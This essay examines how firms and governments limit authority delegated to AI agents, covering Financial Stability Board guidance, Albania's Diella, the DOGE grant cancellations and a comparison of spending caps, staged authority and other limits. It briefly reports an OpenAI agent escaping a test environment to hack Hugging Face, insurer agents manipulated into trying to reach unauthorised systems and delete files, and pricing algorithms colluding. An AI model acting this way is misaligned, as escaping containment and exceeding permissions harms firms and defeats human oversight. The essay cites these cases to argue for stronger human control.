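Customers give a fund manager the power to invest and limit that power by contract, and the firm's board decides how to use it. Many British financial firms must also name a senior manager for each important part of the business. Regulators can fine or ban these managers if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules. An AI agent can't hold such a post, so a firm that replaces a trading desk with software still needs a person to be responsible for it.

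On 15 October 2026 the Financial Stability Board published its final guidance on adopting AI. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the guidance's 12 recommended practices. Four concern the governance of the whole firm, and eight concern particular AI systems, from choosing them to supervising them. The practices are voluntary, and the board says they are not binding international standards.

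The final version is stricter about agents than the June draft. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval and supervise riskier uses more closely. The board had received comments on its draft, and a series of incidents had alarmed policymakers. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

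Risk is a better trigger for requiring approval than monetary value alone. An agent that changes a supplier's bank details moves no money that day, but every later payment goes to the new account. A rule that required approval only above $10,000 would not cover the change.

The Financial Stability Board's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes limits that some firms already place on agents. These firms list prohibited actions and require one or two people to approve transactions above a set value. Some give agents no access to payment systems, so a person must make each payment. The draft also suggests investigating reviewers who approve everything.

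葉 (2026), in *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*, a Chinese summary of an analysis by the law firm Skadden, reports that the final version of the Financial Stability Board's 12 guidelines adds a principle of "least agency". A firm should give an agent only the powers and access its task requires. For example, an agent that compares tyre prices needs to read catalogues but not to make payments. Each agent should also have a unique identifier, so that the firm's logs show whether a person or an agent took an action.

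DIGIT reports a case from the final guidance in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they had no right to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A manipulated agent does much less damage if it lacks permission to delete files.

The draft had also described firms adapting their personnel procedures to treat agents as "synthetic employees", but the board removed this from the final version. Firms should instead recognise that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, Reuters reports.

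Removing the idea of AI as an employee was sensible. An employee told to cut costs at any price will usually ask what that means, but an AI system may not, and many copies of it can act on the same misunderstanding at once. The label could also have made it less clear who was to blame, because a firm can discipline a trader but not software. The Financial Stability Board had already written in June that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" when machines do most of the monitoring.

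Some useful systems take too many steps for people to approve each one. In the final report, 葉 describes a multinational bank whose agents monitor more than 80 million transaction signals a day, or over 900 a second. The bank's fraud losses in the first half of 2026 were more than 20% lower than a year earlier. With a system like this, people can only decide how much autonomy to allow, set the boundaries and watch the overall results, an arrangement the board calls "human-in-command".

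No one can fine a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but the guidance may still influence the rules regulators write. The board's members include 71 authorities from 25 jurisdictions, according to 葉. The financial industry association GFMA (2026) welcomed the board's efforts to promote a consistent approach across countries.

Some firms are already adopting similar limits. In its response to the draft, JPMorganChase listed defined authority for each agent, escalation of riskier actions, circuit breakers and clear human accountability among its own practices. Large banks have the staff to do this and plenty to lose from an agent's mistake.

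AI Standards Lab objects in its *Response to Consultation* that the first practice ties the use of AI to the firm's appetite for risk, which lets managers expose society to as much risk as they like. The final list still refers to the firm's risk appetite. This is a serious weakness, because a bank's managers don't bear all the losses when the bank fails. Binding rules such as pre-trade limits still restrict the risks firms can take, but they cover only some of what agents can do.

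### Automatic budget cuts and an AI minister

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the US Supreme Court limited who may run a budget formula. A 1985 law set targets for the federal deficit and ordered automatic spending cuts whenever the government missed them. The comptroller general, whom Congress could remove, calculated the cuts, and the president had to carry them out. The Court struck down this arrangement, holding that even calculating the cuts required judgement about the facts and the law, which made it a job for the executive branch. Congress then gave the task to the president's budget office.

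The same reasoning would probably apply to an AI that calculated the cuts. Congress could write a formula and let officials use software to apply it, but an executive official would have to be responsible for the estimates. This requirement is sensible because a small change in the forecast deficit could change the cuts by billions of dollars.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Diella had begun that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website. Rama planned to hand it decisions about tenders step by step.

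Diella, Albania's virtual minister, has little or no legal authority of its own. Albania's constitution lets only people who could sit in parliament become ministers, and a program can't stand for election. The president's decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and running Diella. Parliament can question Rama about a bad contract and remove his government, so it is clearer who is legally accountable than Diella's title suggests.

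Taking the final choice away from officials could prevent some bribery, but corruption can start before any bids arrive. Suppose an official wants a friend's company to supply ambulances and knows that only this company has any in stock. If the official requires delivery within ten days, the friend's company would win even if Diella compared the bids impartially.

Delegation also gives people more reason to bribe those who build and run the system. In December 2025, Albanian prosecutors had the head and deputy head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging the agency's tenders. The case shows why outsiders should be able to inspect the system and its instructions, though it isn't evidence that anyone tampered with Diella.

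### The cancelled humanities grants

In April 2025 the US National Endowment for the Humanities, which pays for work by museums, scholars and film-makers, cancelled about 1,400 grants worth more than $100 million. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had helped to choose the grants by using keywords and asking ChatGPT whether grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion.

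ChatGPT's part was small and easy to copy. It sorted short descriptions, which a clerk could also have done, but it let two or three people get through the whole list quickly. They also had little reason to learn what the projects were about.

Congress funds the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), and by law the NEH's chair decides on grants after taking advice from a council. DOGE had no such power under that law. Three scholarly associations, including the American Historical Association, sued over the cancellation of grants. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) describes depositions and records detailing the role of DOGE's staff. In March 2026 the three associations asked the court to rule without a trial, arguing among other things that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

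In May 2026 a federal judge ruled that DOGE's grant cancellations were unlawful. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports the judge's finding that DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics to carry them out. Using ChatGPT was no defence, because this would have been just as wrong if people had drawn up the list by hand.

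In July, Judge Indira Talwani barred the Trump administration from cutting grants under a clause about agency priorities, which it had used to cut billions of dollars of funding (Casey, 2026, *Federal judge bars Trump administration from using obscure clause*). 23 states had sued over the clause. One of Talwani's reasons was that the Constitution requires the government to state the conditions on its money unambiguously. If other courts agree, officials won't be able to defend an AI's cuts with a vague rule that recipients couldn't have understood when they accepted the money.

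These rulings show that courts can still reverse an allocation decision, but the first one came about 13 months after the cancellations. A museum that dismissed its staff in the meantime can't simply rehire them all when it wins. A good limit would have blocked the cancellations until an authorised official had read the files.

### The dispute of November 2026

By late 2026 people in the industry were arguing over much larger delegations. On 25 November Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.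 Anthropic replied that it trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

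Amodei's distinction works well for a car but less well for allocation. Software that buys medicines for one hospital is completing a task. If the same software buys for every hospital in the country and decides which of them go short, it is making health policy, even though each order looks the same. The law could therefore require public approval once a system controls more than a certain share of a vital resource.

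AI company executives have no right to hand over a country's decisions. They can sell a system, but a legislature would have to give it power over public money or the armed forces. In a democracy, voters also need a way to reverse that choice later. In Britain, for example, Parliament can't stop a future parliament from repealing its laws, so a later one could legally take back any power given to an AI. That might still be impossible in practice if nobody could do the work the AI had taken over.

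Five days after the Axios report, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The announcement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, proposes a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote it in 2027, during its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

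A G20 statement would not legally bind its members, and they could easily sign it while disagreeing about what control means. One government might consider an official who approves a thousand plans an hour to be in control. The statement would be more useful if it required each country to name the person who can switch off each major public system, and to test every year whether the public service keeps working when that system is off. Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, so binding limits in Britain may take longer.

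### Comparing five limits

Companies and governments can limit what they delegate without waiting for an international agreement. They can choose from several limits, which address different failures and have different drawbacks.

| Limit | Failure it addresses | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | A wrong estimate or runaway agent causes a huge loss | Delays to large orders that are correct | Many small losses below the cap |
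| Staged authority | A new system gets more power than its record justifies | Months or years of slower work | Rare errors, and changes in the model |
| Supplier diversity | One supplier fails or makes unacceptable demands | A second contract, and more testing | Mistakes that both suppliers make |
| Manual fallback | The system stops, or people want to take the work back | Staff, training and practice | A wrong plan that nobody notices |
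| Expiry date | Delegation continues because nobody reconsiders it | Regular reviews, and a risk of gaps in service | Reviews that approve everything |

Spending caps are usually the best place to start. Suppose a garage chain requires a manager's approval before its agent spends more than $50,000 in a day. On ten days a year the correct order is larger, and each delay costs $2,000, so the cap costs $20,000 a year. A runaway agent could lose $5 million in a day without the cap, which limits the loss to $50,000 if staff notice by evening. The cap therefore pays for itself if the chance of such a failure is above 0.4% a year.

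The AI Standards Lab would make caps, restricted scope and automatic circuit breakers the main protection for agents in finance, along with gradual introduction in real conditions. Testing before use would come second, because groups of agents can behave in ways that don't appear in a test. This order is right, since a cap limits the damage even from a mistake nobody foresaw. In war, however, a battery under attack may need more shells than its limit allows, and waiting for approval could do serious harm, so an officer close to the fighting should be able to raise the limit immediately.

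Under staged authority, an agent starts by making proposals and gains authority as its record improves. Britain's Mills Review of AI in retail finance uses the same five human roles as Feng and colleagues, from operator to observer. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the review found that accountability becomes harder to trace as the human's role moves towards observer, especially when models change over time. A firm should therefore name the person who answers for the agent each time it raises the agent's authority.

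A good record takes longer to build than most managers would guess. As with random sampling, ruling out a rate of one serious error per 1,000 decisions with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent decisions without a serious error. An agent that places 20 orders a day could make that many decisions in 150 working days, but a factory that makes one steel plan a month would need 250 years.

The count should also start again when the supplier changes the model. If the supplier does this every three months, the ordering agent never finishes its trial. Firms can keep the same version for longer, but then they wait longer for improvements. 3,000 good orders for tyres are also weak evidence that the agent can be trusted to buy a warehouse, so staged authority is best for small decisions that a firm makes often.

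A second supplier is worth paying for only if it keeps working often enough when the first one fails. Suppose outages at a bank's main AI supplier cost it $600,000 a year, and keeping a second supplier ready would cost $200,000 a year. The second supplier would save the bank $300,000 a year if half of the outages affected both suppliers, but only $120,000, less than it costs, if 80% did. The bank should therefore find out whether both suppliers use the same cloud data centres before it signs the second contract.

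A second supplier also lets the bank switch if the first one doubles its price. But using different suppliers can't prevent every failure that involves several firms. For example, the AI Standards Lab cites experiments in which pricing algorithms came to charge more than competitive prices even though they learned separately and did not communicate.

A manual fallback protects against both outages and a supplier's demands, as long as people can still do the work. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance mentions it as one way to keep a service running if a supplier fails or a contract ends. The AI Standards Lab replies that using AI weakens the skills the fallback depends on. The Lab wants firms to prove that the fallback works, for example by regularly testing staff without AI.

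Having ten employees practise processing orders without the agent for one day a month, at $400 each per day, costs $48,000 a year. They may be able to process only 200 of the 1,000 orders that the agent handles daily, so the company has to decide in advance which orders come first. A hospital supplier should put orders for urgent medicines first, whatever they are worth. Companies can easily cut this practice in a good year, so regulators should require it for essential services.

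A delegation with an expiry date ends by default, so the people who want to continue it have to make their case, rather than the people who want to end it. Congress's 2001 authorisation for the use of force after the September 11 attacks had no expiry date, and presidents were still relying on it two decades later against groups that didn't exist in 2001. By contrast, Congress put an expiry date on the part of the Patriot Act that let investigators demand business records. It renewed the power several times, then let it lapse in March 2020.

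Renewal can also become a habit. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. A review of an AI system's authority should therefore require new evidence, such as the errors people found in a sample of its decisions, and someone other than the system's manager should decide whether to renew it.

The limits also depend on one another. Giving an agent more authority leaves staff with less practice, which weakens the manual fallback. Without a fallback or another supplier, an expiry date can't be enforced, because a hospital can't let its ordering system lapse if nobody else can order medicines. Limits are easiest to agree before a system is in use. ARI warns that military programmes gain supporters during procurement and the forces then come to depend on them. An army or a ministry would do better to put the expiry date, and money for the staff who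 could take over, into the first contract.
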